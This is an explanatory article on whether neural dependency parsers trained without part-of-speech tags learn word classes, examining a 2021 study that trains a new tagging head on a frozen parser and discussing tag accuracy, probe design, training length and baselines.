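# Testing what neural dependency parsers know about word classes by training a new tagging head on a frozen parser

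## Dependency parsers, word classes and why tags stopped helping

A dependency parser is a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence by linking each word to the word it depends on and labelling the link. In "Mary can open the can", the main verb, "open", depends on no other word and is the root. "Mary" depends on "open" as its subject, the first "can" depends on "open" as an auxiliary verb, and the second "can" depends on "open" as its object. "The" depends on the second "can" as its determiner. The word that another word depends on is called its governor, the label on the link is called the relation, and all the links in a sentence make up its dependency tree.

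Word classes, or parts of speech, are a separate layer of description. The first "can" is an auxiliary and the second is a noun. A program that assigns these classes is called a tagger, and the labels it assigns are called tags. A dependency parser is trained to predict only governors and relations, not tags. But a parser that attaches the first "can" as an auxiliary and the second as an object makes much the same distinction as a tagger, so it may have learned word classes in the process.

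Research on this question draws mostly on Universal Dependencies (UD), an open project whose contributors annotate text in many languages with one shared scheme of tags and relations. Its unit is the treebank, a collection of sentences that each come with a tree. Version 2.17, of November 2025, held 339 treebanks in 186 languages according to Universal Dependencies' *Download UD treebanks*, and version 2.18 followed in May 2026. Words in UD carry one of 17 universal part-of-speech tags, or UPOS tags, which Universal Dependencies' *Universal POS tags* sorts into three groups:

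| Group | Tags |
|---|---|
| Open classes | ADJ (adjective), ADV (adverb), INTJ (interjection), NOUN, PROPN (proper noun), VERB |
| Closed classes | ADP (adposition: a preposition or postposition), AUX (auxiliary), CCONJ (coordinating conjunction), DET (determiner), NUM (numeral), PART (particle), PRON (pronoun), SCONJ (subordinating conjunction) |
| Other | PUNCT (punctuation), SYM (symbol), X (anything else) |

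Open classes constantly gain new words, while closed classes rarely do. The tags for the example sentence are PROPN AUX VERB DET NOUN.

Researchers usually grade a parser by its labelled attachment score (LAS), the percentage of words that it gives both the right governor and the right relation. Suppose a parser gets everything in "Mary can open the can" right except that it labels the second "can" as a subject. Four of the five words are fully correct, so the LAS is 80. The unlabelled attachment score (UAS), which ignores relations, is 100. Most of the differences discussed below are much smaller than 20 points, often half a point or less.

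### What a neural parser takes in

Before it parses anything, a neural parser turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers. Smith, de Lhoneux and colleagues (2018), in *An Investigation of the Interactions Between Pre-Trained Word Embeddings, Character Models*, describe the usual ingredients. Each word form has a word vector, which the parser either learns from scratch or takes over from earlier training on a large body of raw text (a "pre-trained" vector). A small network reads the word's spelling letter by letter and produces a character vector, so that an unfamiliar word ending in "-ly" still gets a useful description. The parser may also take a tag vector, one for each UPOS tag. It then joins the pieces end to end:

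x = word vector ⊕ character vector ⊕ (optionally) tag vector

A BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the sentence in both directions, takes in these vectors and gives each word a new vector, called its hidden state, that depends on both the word and its neighbours. The two "can"s have identical word and character vectors but different hidden states, because one follows "Mary" and the other follows "the".

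The last component builds the tree from the hidden states. A transition-based parser reads from left to right and builds the tree through a series of small decisions. A graph-based parser scores every possible link and looks for the best-scoring tree. The standard graph-based design is the biaffine parser, which Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Is POS Tagging Necessary or Even Helpful for Neural Dependency Parsing?*, set out in full. A small network derives two vectors from each hidden state, one for the word as a dependent (d) and one for the word as a governor (g). The score for word j governing word i is

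score(i ← j) = [dᵢ ; 1]ᵀ W gⱼ

where W is a matrix of learned weights. The extra 1 adds a term that depends on word j alone, in effect how likely j is to govern anything. A similar component picks the relation.

Gold tags come from human annotation. Ordinary text lacks this annotation, so in practice a parser that takes tags as input must use predicted tags, which come from a tagger and include its mistakes.

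A probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property from the hidden states of an already trained network, whose own weights stay frozen. If a probe can predict UPOS tags from the hidden states of a parser that never received any, those states must carry information about word classes. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez (2021), in *What Taggers Fail to Learn, Parsers Need the Most*, ran this test by replacing a parser's biaffine component with a new tagging head. A puzzle about tags as input motivated the test.

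### From indispensable to marginal

Before neural networks, parsers relied heavily on tags. Their features were specific words and word combinations, most of which occur rarely or never in a treebank, so they used tags to capture more general patterns such as "verb followed by noun". Zhou and colleagues recount that accuracy dropped dramatically without tag features. But tagging errors also led to wrong links in the parse. Earlier work on Chinese found that using predicted rather than correct tags lowered UAS by about 6 points.

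The first neural parsers still used tags as input. According to Smith and colleagues, tag vectors improved Chen and Manning's 2014 parser by 1.7 points of LAS in English and almost 10 in Chinese. In *Transition-Based Dependency Parsing with Stack Long Short-Term Memory*, Dyer, Ballesteros and colleagues (2015) removed the tags from their own parser and lost only 0.6 points in English, against 6.6 in Chinese. The difference between predicted and gold tags explains at least part of this contrast, because the English tags came from a tagger with 97.3% accuracy and the Chinese tags were gold. Dyer and colleagues concluded that predicted tags in English "add very little value".

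Smith and colleagues measured the difference directly. They trained a transition-based parser on nine UD treebanks and supplied it with no tags, with tags from two taggers (UDPipe, a baseline system, and Stanford's, which had won a 2017 parsing competition), or with gold tags. They did this for a bare parser with randomly initialised word vectors and again for one with pre-trained word vectors and character vectors. These are the mean LAS figures:

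| Tags supplied | Bare word vectors | Pre-trained word vectors and character vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 80.3 |
| UDPipe | 73.4 | 80.2 |
| Stanford | 75.9 | 81.0 |
| Gold | 78.4 | 83.8 |

Any tags help the bare parser a great deal. For the better-equipped parser, UDPipe tags add nothing and Stanford tags add 0.7 points, while gold tags still add 3.5. (The two taggers are not perfectly comparable, because the parser trained on gold tags when tested with Stanford tags but on predicted tags when tested with UDPipe tags.) The better-equipped parser could therefore still benefit from information about word classes, but the taggers, although right about the great majority of words, apparently did not supply the part it could use.

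### How accurate do the tags have to be?

Tags may have stopped helping because taggers were not yet accurate enough. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez (2020), in *On the Frailty of Universal POS Tags for Neural UD Parsers*, tested this by varying tagging accuracy. They used two parsers, the graph-based Biaffine and the transition-based UUParser, on nine UD treebanks: Ancient Greek, Chinese, English, Finnish, Hebrew, Russian, Tamil, Uyghur and Wolof. For each treebank they trained an ordinary tagger and saved copies as its accuracy passed set levels from 60% upwards. A half-trained tagger has probably learned the easy patterns and gets the harder ones systematically wrong, which is closer to how real taggers fail than random errors would be. The main comparison used taggers at 60, 70, 80, 86, 91 and 93%, as far as each language allowed. Only English, Hebrew and Russian reached 93%.

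As expected, parsers trained on gold tags produced worse trees when the tags at test time were worse. Surprisingly, parsers trained on predicted tags scored almost the same whether tagging accuracy was 60% or 93%, and almost none of them beat the same parser with no tags. The few that did were only marginally better, and they had the least accurate taggers. One plausible reading is that a parser learns to put little weight on tags that were unreliable in training. Tamil, the smallest of the nine treebanks, was the one exception, and only with UUParser. The size of the character vectors didn't matter much either. Across sizes from 32 to 500, predicted tags did worse on average than no tags with both parsers.

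Gold tags, on the other hand, helped more than the trend at lower accuracies would lead one to expect. To see where the climb begins, Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez added four treebanks with unusually accurate taggers. The LAS figures, without tags and then with predicted tags, were:

| Treebank | Tagger accuracy | UUParser: none / predicted | Biaffine: none / predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | 98.26% | 87.92 / 88.03 | 90.33 / 89.57 |
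| Japanese | 97.69% | 92.74 / 92.94 | 93.54 / 93.66 |
| Polish | 97.52% | 85.60 / 85.57 | 90.94 / 89.97 |
| Latin | 97.46% | 84.25 / 83.99 | 88.74 / 88.47 |

UUParser gained 0.11 points in Catalan and 0.20 in Japanese. The paper's text reports a gain only for UUParser, but its own figures show that Biaffine also rose by 0.12 in Japanese, while losing most of a point in Catalan and almost a full point in Polish. From these results, the paper infers that the benefit of tags rises sharply somewhere between 98% and 100% tagging accuracy, but this extrapolates from very small gains, and no tagger in the study scored between 98.26% and 100%. The evidence is much firmer that predicted tags were rarely worth using at the accuracies real taggers reached.

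Later work suggests that tags can still help on small treebanks. In *Parsing linearizations appreciate PoS tags*, Muñoz-Ortiz, Anderson and colleagues (2022) simulated taggers of different accuracy on 16 treebanks, from Skolt Sami with 200 trees to Estonian with about 31,000. A graph-based parser averaged 73.74 LAS without tags, 74.08 with tags at 90% accuracy and 77.27 at 97.5%. The gain at 90% came from the smallest treebanks, where LAS rose from 58.40 to 60.40, while on the largest it fell from 87.72 to 86.62. Sequence-labelling parsers, which are faster and give each word a label encoding its links, benefited from tags with accuracy as low as 80%.

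The 3.5-point gain at 97.5% tagging accuracy might not hold for a real tagger with that accuracy. To simulate accuracies above the real tagger's, the experiment kept some of the tagger's errors and corrected the rest, so the parser received correct tags for words the tagger had got wrong. The gain fits the suspicion that the words taggers miss are the ones that matter.

### Spelling as a substitute, and what joint training adds

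Tags may have stopped helping because something else in the input provides the same information. Zhou and colleagues tested this by adding one input at a time to a biaffine parser, using the English Penn Treebank and two Chinese datasets, which have their own, finer tag sets rather than UPOS. With word vectors alone, LAS on the development data was 93.42 in English and 85.30 and 84.43 in Chinese. Adding predicted tags raised it to 93.92, 85.94 and 85.12. Using character vectors instead of tags raised it slightly further, to 93.97, 86.09 and 85.23. Adding tags to the character vectors lowered LAS by 0.09 points in English and raised it by less than 0.1 in Chinese.

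This makes sense because prefixes and endings mark many words as verbs or adjectives, which lets a parser treat a rare word like the common words that resemble it. Parsers used to rely on tags for this.

All of this concerns a pipeline, in which the tagger runs first and passes its tags to the parser. Zhou and colleagues also trained the two together. In their best design, called Stack, the parser receives the tagger's hidden states instead of its tags, and both components learn from the sum of their errors. Because the tagger doesn't have to choose one tag, its uncertainty about a word can reach the parser. Stack raised LAS from 94.34 to 94.53 on the English test set, and from 86.00 to 86.44 and from 85.40 to 85.88 on the two Chinese test sets. All three gains were statistically significant. The pipeline did slightly worse than parsing without tags on each test set.

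So training on tags can still improve a parser that benefits little from predicted tags as input. It is harder to tell how much of the improvement comes from the tags, because Stack also gives the parser the output of a second BiLSTM. A version in which the tagger and parser shared a single BiLSTM gained 0.3 points on one Chinese development set and almost nothing on the other two datasets. When Zhou and colleagues built their parser on BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text, Stack's gains shrank to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1 points.

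### Parsers without tags today

In 2026 a parser that takes no tags is an ordinary choice. Rutherford and Thientong (2026), in *ThaiTrees*, parsed about 204 million words of Thai with a model that needs neither tags nor dictionary forms. A separate tagger, which tagged 90.64% of test words correctly, added the UPOS tags afterwards without changing any dependency links. Padovani, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CAIT*, compared several parsers on English conversations between children and adults. The most accurate, at 92.51 LAS, neither takes nor produces tags, so they trained a separate tagger for linguists who want both tags and trees. Other work has moved tags from the input to the output. *Pretraining and Benchmarking Modern Encoders for Latvian* (2026) has one network predict tags and trees side by side.

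Not every parser follows this practice. *DPH Parser* (2026) describes a system whose hand-written grammar rules refer to word classes, so it needs tags before it can start parsing. Its tagger passes on several candidate tags for each word because the most likely tag does not always lead to the best tree.

Tags may still help in Thai, even though the parser behind ThaiTrees works without them. Its configuration comes from *Thai Universal Dependency Treebank* by Sriwirote, Leong and colleagues (2024), who trained parsers on two small treebanks of 1,000 and 3,627 trees with gold tags, predicted tags or none. On the smaller treebank, nine of their 36 parsers scored below the 77.53 LAS of an earlier Thai parser. Most of those nine used no tags, although only a third of the 36 were tagless. This fits the pattern from 2022, in which tags still help when there are few training trees, but it does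 not separate the effect of predicted tags from that of gold ones.

### Two explanations

Gold tags help a lot and predicted tags help little, possibly because the parser already infers word classes from the words, their spelling and their context. If so, correct tags on easy words are redundant, and the only useful tags are those on hard words, which taggers get wrong. Tags and character vectors were nearly interchangeable in Zhou and colleagues' experiments, which suggests this explanation is right.

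The other explanation is that predicted tags do carry useful information, but the errors among them mislead the parser and cancel the gain. Bad tags can do damage, since parsers trained on gold tags got steadily less accurate as the tags they were given got worse. On one of the Chinese datasets, Zhou and colleagues' joint model scored 88.38 LAS on words it had tagged correctly and 42.59 on words it had tagged wrongly. Some of that gap must be damage from the errors, but probably not all of it, because a word that is hard to tag may well be hard to attach whatever tag it gets.

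The two explanations are compatible, and Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez allowed for both in 2020, suggesting that parsers may learn so much about word classes on their own that what a tagger adds can't make up for the harm its errors do. The first half of that proposal can be tested directly. If a parser trained without tags has inferred word classes, a small classifier should be able to recover them from its hidden states, and it should also get most of the words wrong that an ordinary tagger gets wrong.

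## Running the probe: freeze the parser and train a new tagging head

Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez ran this test in 2021 on 11 languages. For each language they trained a parser and, separately, an ordinary tagger. They then replaced the parser's biaffine scorer, the component that turns hidden states into links, with a new tagging head. The head was a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that passes its input through a few layers of weights, and it started with random weights. They froze the rest of the parser and trained the head for one epoch (one pass through the training data) to predict UPOS tags. They then used it to tag the test sentences and compared its errors with the ordinary tagger's.

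They also gave each trained tagger a new head, again training it for one epoch with everything else frozen. This retrained-head tagger is a check on the procedure. A tagger's hidden states certainly contain the information behind its tags, because its old head predicted the tags from them. If the new head did much worse than the old one, the procedure would be at fault. In every language except Tamil, the new head came within a point of the old one or slightly beat it.

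```
for each treebank:
    parser = train(word and character vectors, BiLSTM, biaffine scorer) on gold trees
    tagger = train(word and character vectors, BiLSTM, MLP) on gold UPOS tags
    record the tagger's errors on the test set

    for network in (parser, tagger):
        remove the biaffine scorer or the old MLP
        head = new MLP with random weights
        freeze every weight outside the head
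        for each batch in one pass through the training data:
            loss = cross-entropy(head(hidden states), gold UPOS tags)
            update the head's weights
        record the head's errors on the test set

    compare the parser head's errors with the tagger's errors
```

### What changes inside the network

The BiLSTM reads the input vectors x₁ … xₙ, each a word vector joined to a character vector, and gives word i the hidden state

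hᵢ = LSTM_forward(x₁ … xᵢ) ⊕ LSTM_backward(xₙ … xᵢ)

With several BiLSTM layers, each layer takes the previous layer's output as input, and hᵢ is the last layer's output. The parser and the tagger have the same design up to this point.

The parser then applies the biaffine scorer, which comes from *Deep Biaffine Attention for Neural Dependency Parsing* by Dozat and Manning (2016). The small networks that supply its dependent and governor vectors are MLPs, often called projections:

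dᵢ = MLP_dep(hᵢ),  gⱼ = MLP_gov(hⱼ)

In training, the parser assigns each word its highest-scoring governor. At test time, a search algorithm ensures the chosen links form a tree. The component that picks the relation has its own pair of projections.

The probe can't reuse this scorer. The number of possible governors depends on the length of the sentence, so the scorer has to compare words in pairs, whereas a tag belongs to a single word and comes from a fixed list of 17. An ordinary classifier suits that job. With one hidden layer, the tagging head is

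zᵢ = B f(A hᵢ + a) + b

p(t | i) = exp(zᵢ,ₜ) / Σₛ exp(zᵢ,ₛ)

where f is a simple non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero, and zᵢ holds one score per tag. The second line, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Over N training words with gold tags tᵢ, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | i)

and it is small when the head gives the gold tags high probability. Training changes only A, a, B and b. In an ordinary tagger the same loss would also change the BiLSTM and reshape the hidden states until tags were easy to read from them. Freezing prevents this, so hᵢ remains exactly what training on dependency trees made it.

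### Treebanks and settings

The 11 treebanks come from version 2.6 of UD, each in a language from a different family: Arabic (the PADT treebank), Basque (BDT), Finnish (TDT), Indonesian (GSD), Irish (IDT), Japanese (GSD), Korean (Kaist), Tamil (TTB), Turkish (IMST), Vietnamese (VTB) and Wolof (WTB). The word vectors come from fastText, a collection of pre-trained vectors for many languages. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez compressed each one to 100 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions along which the vectors vary most. An LSTM run over each word's letters produced the character vectors.

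They chose the network's dimensions in a small search on the Finnish, Irish, Turkish and Wolof development data. The result is a slimmer version of Dozat and Manning's parser:

| Setting | Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez | Dozat and Manning |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM layers | 3 | 3 |
| BiLSTM size | 200 | 400 in each direction |
| Projections for governors | 100 | 500 |
| Projections for relations | 50 | 100 |
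| Dropout (share of values randomly set to zero in training) | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Learning rate | 0.002 | 0.002 |

The batch size (the amount of data used for each weight update) was 30. Parsers and taggers trained for up to 200 epochs, stopping early if performance on the development data did not improve for 20 epochs.

This type of parser is ten years old but still in use, especially for languages with small treebanks. In *Dependency Parsing Across the Resource Spectrum*, Guan, Buzaaba and Fellbaum (2026) compared four parsers on twelve languages and found that the biaffine LSTM parser consistently outperformed those built on large pre-trained transformers when training data was scarce. With more data, the transformer-based parsers did better.

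### Earlier probes of frozen networks

Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez describe their procedure as similar to the one in Vania, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues' 2019 paper. *A systematic comparison of methods for low-resource dependency parsing* tested ways to improve parsers for languages with very little annotated text, among them North Sámi. Creating extra training sentences by cropping existing ones or moving their parts around improved parsing. To find out why, Vania and colleagues trained parsers without tags, froze them, and trained a feed-forward classifier (an MLP) on 6,321 words to predict tags from the BiLSTM's output. The classifier was more accurate on 11 of 13 tags when the parser's training data included the extra sentences.

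Vania and colleagues compared parsers with each other. A weak classifier would have lowered all the parsers' scores, perhaps by similar amounts, so the comparison could still have been valid. The 2021 study compares a parser's new head with a fully trained tagger, so any weakness in the head lowers only the parser's score. The details of the head therefore matter more than they did in 2019.

Blevins, Levy and Zettlemoyer (2018) had already run this kind of probe on a biaffine parser in *Deep RNNs Encode Soft Hierarchical Syntax*. They examined four networks, trained for dependency parsing, translation, language modelling (predicting the next word) and semantic role labelling (working out who did what to whom), and trained a separate classifier on each layer of each network. They trace the method to work on translation networks by Shi and colleagues in 2016 and Belinkov and colleagues in 2017,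 which also aimed to find out whether a network had learned grammar it wasn't trained to predict.

### Choices in the set-up

The parser under test should receive no tags, because the new head may simply recover them. When Blevins and colleagues gave their parser gold tags, a classifier on its input vectors got 99.9% of words right. The 2021 paper describes parsers with several kinds of tag input for a later experiment but mentions none for the probe, so the probed parsers presumably received no tags.

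The next choice is whether to attach the head to the BiLSTM's output or to the projections. The BiLSTM's output is the natural place to test whether the parser has information about word classes at all. According to Dozat and Manning, that vector has to help find the word's governor and dependents, rule out other words, label the links and pass information to neighbouring words. The projections are meant to remove whatever a particular decision doesn't need. A head attached to them would therefore test only what information remains when the parser picks a governor or a relation. If tags could be read from the BiLSTM's output but not from the projections, the parser would have the information but discard it before making those decisions.

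The 2021 paper doesn't say where the new head was attached, but it treats the projections as part of the "biaffine structure" that the head replaced. This suggests the head was attached to the BiLSTM's output, which is where Vania and colleagues attached their classifier.

Even then, the top BiLSTM layer may not be the best one to probe. In Blevins and colleagues' network for semantic role labelling, tagging accuracy was 90.6% after the first layer and only 53.9% after the last. A head trained only on the top layer would have missed most of the information about word classes in the earlier layers. Probing every layer takes little extra compute, since most of the compute goes into training the parser, which is already done.

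The head can be linear or have hidden layers. A linear head computes one weighted sum per tag, so it can only pick up distinctions that are encoded in a simple form in the hidden states. Suppose one number in the hidden state is high after a determiner, another is high for words with a certain ending, and a tag applies when exactly one of the two is high. A linear head can't single out those words from the two numbers, but a head with a hidden layer can. Success with a linear head is therefore stronger evidence that the parser represents word classes in a simple form, while failure with a multilayer head is stronger evidence that the information is missing.

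The multilayer head in the 2021 study makes sense for two reasons. The ordinary taggers also ended in an MLP, so parser and tagger had the same kind of output component. The parser's own scorer also passes the hidden states through MLPs, so the parser can use information that isn't linearly readable. But a larger head can learn more by itself. If the BiLSTM has 200 nodes in each direction, hᵢ holds 400 numbers and a linear head has 400 × 17 + 17 = 6,817 parameters. A head with a 300-unit hidden layer, the size that Blevins and colleagues used, has about 125,000.

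A head trained on the same sentences as the parser may not carry over as well to new text, because the parser's hidden states may be cleaner on sentences it was trained on. Blevins and colleagues avoided this by training their classifiers on data the networks had not been trained on. Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez don't say which sentences they used. They presumably reused the training set, and the calculation below assumes so.

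The paper also omits the new head's size, number of layers and learning rate, and whether dropout stayed on in the frozen network while the head was training. With dropout on, the head would train on hidden states with some values randomly set to zero, even though the network's weights were fixed. Anyone repeating the experiment has to choose these settings, and their choices could change the results by more than some of the differences between languages.

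### How much training is one epoch?

The one-epoch limit seems to be Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez's own addition. They wanted the head to learn to decode what the parser had already encoded, without adding information of its own. The concern is reasonable, because hidden states also carry information about which word they belong to. With enough training, a head could learn for itself that a particular word is usually a noun, and that knowledge would be wrongly attributed to the parser. They concede that more training would probably raise the parser's tagging accuracy, but say it would then be less clear where the improvement came from.

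The amount of training in one epoch depends on the size of the treebank. The batch size of 30 almost certainly means 30 sentences, since 30 words would be only about two sentences. The number of updates per epoch is then the number of training sentences divided by 30, rounded up if the last, incomplete batch is used.

ÚFAL, the Prague institute that distributes the original Tamil treebank, lists 400 training sentences with 6,329 words. *Preparing Korean Data for the Shared Task on Parsing Morphologically Rich Languages* (Choi, 2013) lists 23,010 training sentences with 296,446 words for Korean. Both descriptions are older than UD 2.6, but their test set sizes (1,989 words for Tamil and 28,366 for Korean) match those in the 2021 paper. The Korean total of 27,363 sentences also matches Universal Dependencies' current *UD Korean Kaist* page. The other three counts below come from TensorFlow's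 *universal dependencies* catalogue page. They are for UD 2.10 and may differ slightly from those for UD 2.6.

| Treebank | Training sentences | Updates to the head in one epoch |
|---|---|---|
| Tamil TTB | 400 | 14 |
| Basque BDT | 5,396 | 180 |
| Arabic PADT | 6,075 | 203 |
| Japanese GSD | 7,050 | 235 |
| Korean Kaist | 23,010 | 767 |

The Tamil head gets 14 updates, the last from 10 sentences, and the Korean head gets 767, about 55 times as many. The original Tamil tagger had to train for at least 20 epochs, so it got at least 280 updates.

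Fourteen updates can't take the weights very far. The paper's settings belong to Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size. With both of Adam's averaging constants at 0.9, as they were here, one update can change a weight by at most the learning rate. If the new head used the parser's learning rate of 0.002, no weight in the Tamil head could move by more than 14 × 0.002 = 0.028, against about 1.5 in the Korean one. Random starting weights for a layer with 400 inputs commonly lie between −0.05 and 0.05, so many of the Tamil head's weights would have ended up close to where they began. Hundreds of small changes can still add up to a useful classifier, and the retrained-head tagger for Tamil lost only 2 points. But that was the largest loss of the 11, as one would expect if training was too short. (The next largest was in Korean, where the head had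 the most updates, so length of training can't be the whole story.)

### When an undertrained head looks like missing information

If the head gets a tag wrong, either the parser's hidden states don't encode the word class or the head hasn't yet learned to extract it. The results don't distinguish these two cases, and comparing them with the retrained-head tagger's only partly helps. Training on tags makes the 17 classes easy to separate in the tagger's hidden states, so a new head needs little training. The parser wasn't trained on tags, so its states may encode the same information in a form that is harder for a new head to use. One epoch can therefore be enough for the tagger but too little for the parser.

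Rare tags are the most exposed. For each word, the gradient of the loss with respect to the score of tag t is

p(t | i) − 1 if t is the gold tag, and p(t | i) otherwise

Each update moves a score in the opposite direction from its gradient, so a tag's score rises on words that carry the tag and falls on all others. If a tag applies to one word in a thousand, the Tamil training set would contain about six examples, and a batch of 30 sentences, roughly 475 words, would usually contain none or one. A new head starts by giving each tag a probability of about 1/17, so its probabilities for the rare tag add up to about 28 over the batch. Because this is far above the actual count, the early updates lower the tag's score almost everywhere. The head learns that the tag is rare well before it learns which words carry it, and after 14 updates it may never predict the tag. In Korean, a tag of the same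 frequency would have nearly 300 examples spread over 767 updates.

In the 2021 study, the parsers' tagging heads never predicted INTJ, the tag for interjections. This may mean that parsers don't represent interjections as a class, or equally that the heads were trained on too few of them.

The head's accuracy on a tag depends on more than the tag's frequency. In North Sámi, Vania and colleagues' classifier, on the parser trained without extra sentences, got 91.3% of coordinating conjunctions right, although they made up only 3.4% of the words. It got only 5.9% of proper nouns right, although they were more common, at 4.7%. A language has only a handful of coordinating conjunctions, so a few examples can cover most of them, while new proper nouns keep appearing. A high score on a rare tag is therefore good evidence that the information is easy to read from the parser, but a low score is hard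 to interpret without knowing how much training the head had.

One remedy is to give every head the same number of updates, whatever the size of its treebank. Another is to train for longer and record the accuracy for each tag throughout. If a tag goes from never predicted to mostly right in the third epoch, one epoch was too short to judge that tag. But longer training also brings back the concern that led to the one-epoch limit, because the late improvement could come from the parser's hidden states or from what the head has learned by itself. Longer training is therefore informative only if the same training is also run on a network that never learned to parse.

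## How much of the probe's accuracy comes from the parser

After one epoch of training, the tagging heads on the frozen parsers tagged between 75% and 94% of test words correctly, depending on the language. The table shows the accuracies Anderson and Gómez-Rodríguez report. The averages and the gaps in the last column are calculated from their figures.

| Language | Tagger | Retrained-head tagger | Parser with tagging head | Gap between the last two |
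|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 96.71 | 96.52 | 93.73 | 2.79 |
| Basque | 95.35 | 95.18 | 88.09 | 7.09 |
| Finnish | 96.92 | 96.62 | 92.24 | 4.38 |
| Indonesian | 93.72 | 93.79 | 91.98 | 1.81 |
| Irish | 92.84 | 92.80 | 88.24 | 4.56 |
| Japanese | 97.94 | 97.85 | 92.80 | 5.05 |
| Korean | 95.09 | 94.26 | 86.93 | 7.33 |
| Tamil | 89.29 | 87.28 | 75.41 | 11.87 |
| Turkish | 95.10 | 94.98 | 86.14 | 8.84 |
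| Vietnamese | 87.85 | 87.63 | 83.40 | 4.23 |
| Wolof | 93.85 | 93.79 | 85.81 | 7.98 |
| Average | 94.1 | 93.7 | 87.7 | 6.0 |

Always guessing NOUN, the most common tag, would be right for about a quarter of the words in the 11 test sets, so the heads clearly got useful information from the parsers. The gap between the parser's head and the retrained-head tagger doesn't simply grow with the difficulty of the language. It is smaller in Vietnamese, the hardest language for the ordinary taggers, than in Japanese, the easiest.

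Replacing a tagger's head and training the new one for one epoch lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points on average, so one epoch is enough when the hidden states certainly contain the tags. The retrained-head tagger provides an upper reference point for the parsers' score. The 2021 study has no lower one, which would be the score of the same head on a network that had learned nothing about grammar. The parsers' 87.7% would be strong evidence that they had learned word classes if such a network scored 50%, but almost no evidence if it scored 87%.

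### Scores without any learned grammar

The simplest comparison is a word-lookup baseline, which uses no network. It gives each word the tag that word most often has in the training data, and gives unseen words a default tag. If the training data contained all the words of "Mary can open the can", lookup would probably tag four of the five correctly and mistake the noun "can" for an auxiliary. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax Than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) reports that lookup tagged 89.9% of words correctly on English newspaper text.

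Zhang and Bowman tested how much networks learn about grammar from different training tasks, such as translation and language modelling, and included LSTMs with random weights for comparison. They froze each network and trained a classifier with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to predict the 45 Penn Treebank tags. On the first layer of the untrained LSTM, the classifier reached 93.7% and 93.8% accuracy in two runs, about four points above lookup and only three below the best trained network.

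Random weights can do this well because they still mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and they always mix them in the same way. With enough examples, a classifier can memorise which mixtures go with which tags. Zhang and Bowman tested this explanation by training classifiers to name a neighbouring word from a hidden state, and the untrained LSTMs beat every trained one. They also gave the tagging classifier less data:

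| Share of the classifier's training data | Lookup | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.9 | 93.7–93.8 | 97.0 |
| 10% | 88.6 | 90.5–90.6 | 96.1 |
| 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |

With 1% of the classifier's training data, the untrained LSTM fell below the lookup baseline, while the best trained network lost only about two points. When the classifier had plenty of data, the trained and untrained networks had performed almost equally well.

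These LSTMs started from random word vectors, whereas the parsers of 2021 started from pre-trained fastText vectors. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, made a closer comparison by running an untrained BiLSTM on the trained word vectors of ELMo, a language model made of BiLSTMs. A linear head got 96.3% on the untrained BiLSTM, against 97.2% and 96.6% on ELMo's two BiLSTM layers. Good word vectors and a random mixture of the context were therefore enough to come within a percentage point of trained ELMo.

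A trained network can score lower than an untrained one, however, because training on one task can make other information harder to extract. Some of Zhang and Bowman's autoencoders, which learn to reproduce the sentence they read, scored as low as 70.2% on their second layer, against about 90% for the same layer of an untrained network. So if a tagging head did better on the parser than on an untrained copy, that would show that training on trees had made word classes easier to extract. A tie or a loss would be harder to interpret, since the parser might have gained some information about word classes and lost some about the words themselves.

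### Word-only figures for six of the 11 languages

English figures can't serve as the baseline for Korean or Tamil, because the English test used 45 tags instead of 17, and because more of the test words never occurred in training in languages whose words take many endings. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) has the closest figures for the treebanks of the 2021 study. It uses UD 2.5 and covers six of the same languages, with test sets of almost the same size, so the treebanks are very probably the same.

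Pimentel and colleagues trained classifiers on two types of vector that describe a word without its context. One only identifies the word, which makes the classifier a learned version of lookup. The other is the word's fastText vector. They measured the uncertainty that remains about the tag, estimated as the average −log₂ p(gold tag) on the test set. A classifier that always gives the gold tag a probability of 1 scores 0 bits, and one that always gives it 1/2 scores 1 bit.

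Bits don't convert exactly into accuracy, but they do set a minimum. If the classifier's top choice is wrong, the gold tag has at most half of the probability, which costs at least 1 bit. The error rate therefore can't be higher than the average number of bits:

accuracy ≥ 1 − average bits

| Language | Bits without seeing the word | Bits given the word's identity | Bits given its fastText vector | Minimum accuracy with fastText | Parser's tagging head |
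|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basque | 3.17 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 71% | 88.1% |
| Finnish | 3.17 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 81% | 92.2% |
| Indonesian | 3.24 | 0.64 | 0.35 | 65% | 92.0% |
| Korean | 3.04 | 1.15 | 0.60 | 40% | 86.9% |
| Tamil | 3.15 | 1.57 | 0.47 | 53% | 75.4% |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.88 | 0.23 | 77% | 86.1% |

The true accuracies are probably much higher than these minimums, because a confident mistake adds several bits of loss. If mistakes in Turkish add 3 bits each on average, the fastText classifier, which sees each word on its own, would get at least 92% of words right, more than the head that reads the parser's hidden states. The comparison would still be unfair, because Pimentel and colleagues trained 50 classifiers for each estimate, kept the best, and did not limit training to one epoch.

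The measurements in bits are firmer evidence of what information the parsers started with. FastText vectors remove between 80% (Korean) and 94% (Finnish) of the uncertainty about tags, and the parsers received these vectors as input, though in compressed form. The untrained network used as a baseline should therefore keep the fastText vectors and randomise everything above them. Both missing baselines would be easy to add, since lookup only requires counting and the untrained network only requires training a new head.

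### Control tasks and selectivity

These baselines would still leave it unclear how much a head had learned by itself. Hewitt and Liang designed control tasks to measure this. For each word form in the vocabulary, they drew a tag at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. For example, if "can" is assigned ADP, every "can" in the treebank is tagged ADP, including both in "Mary can open the can".

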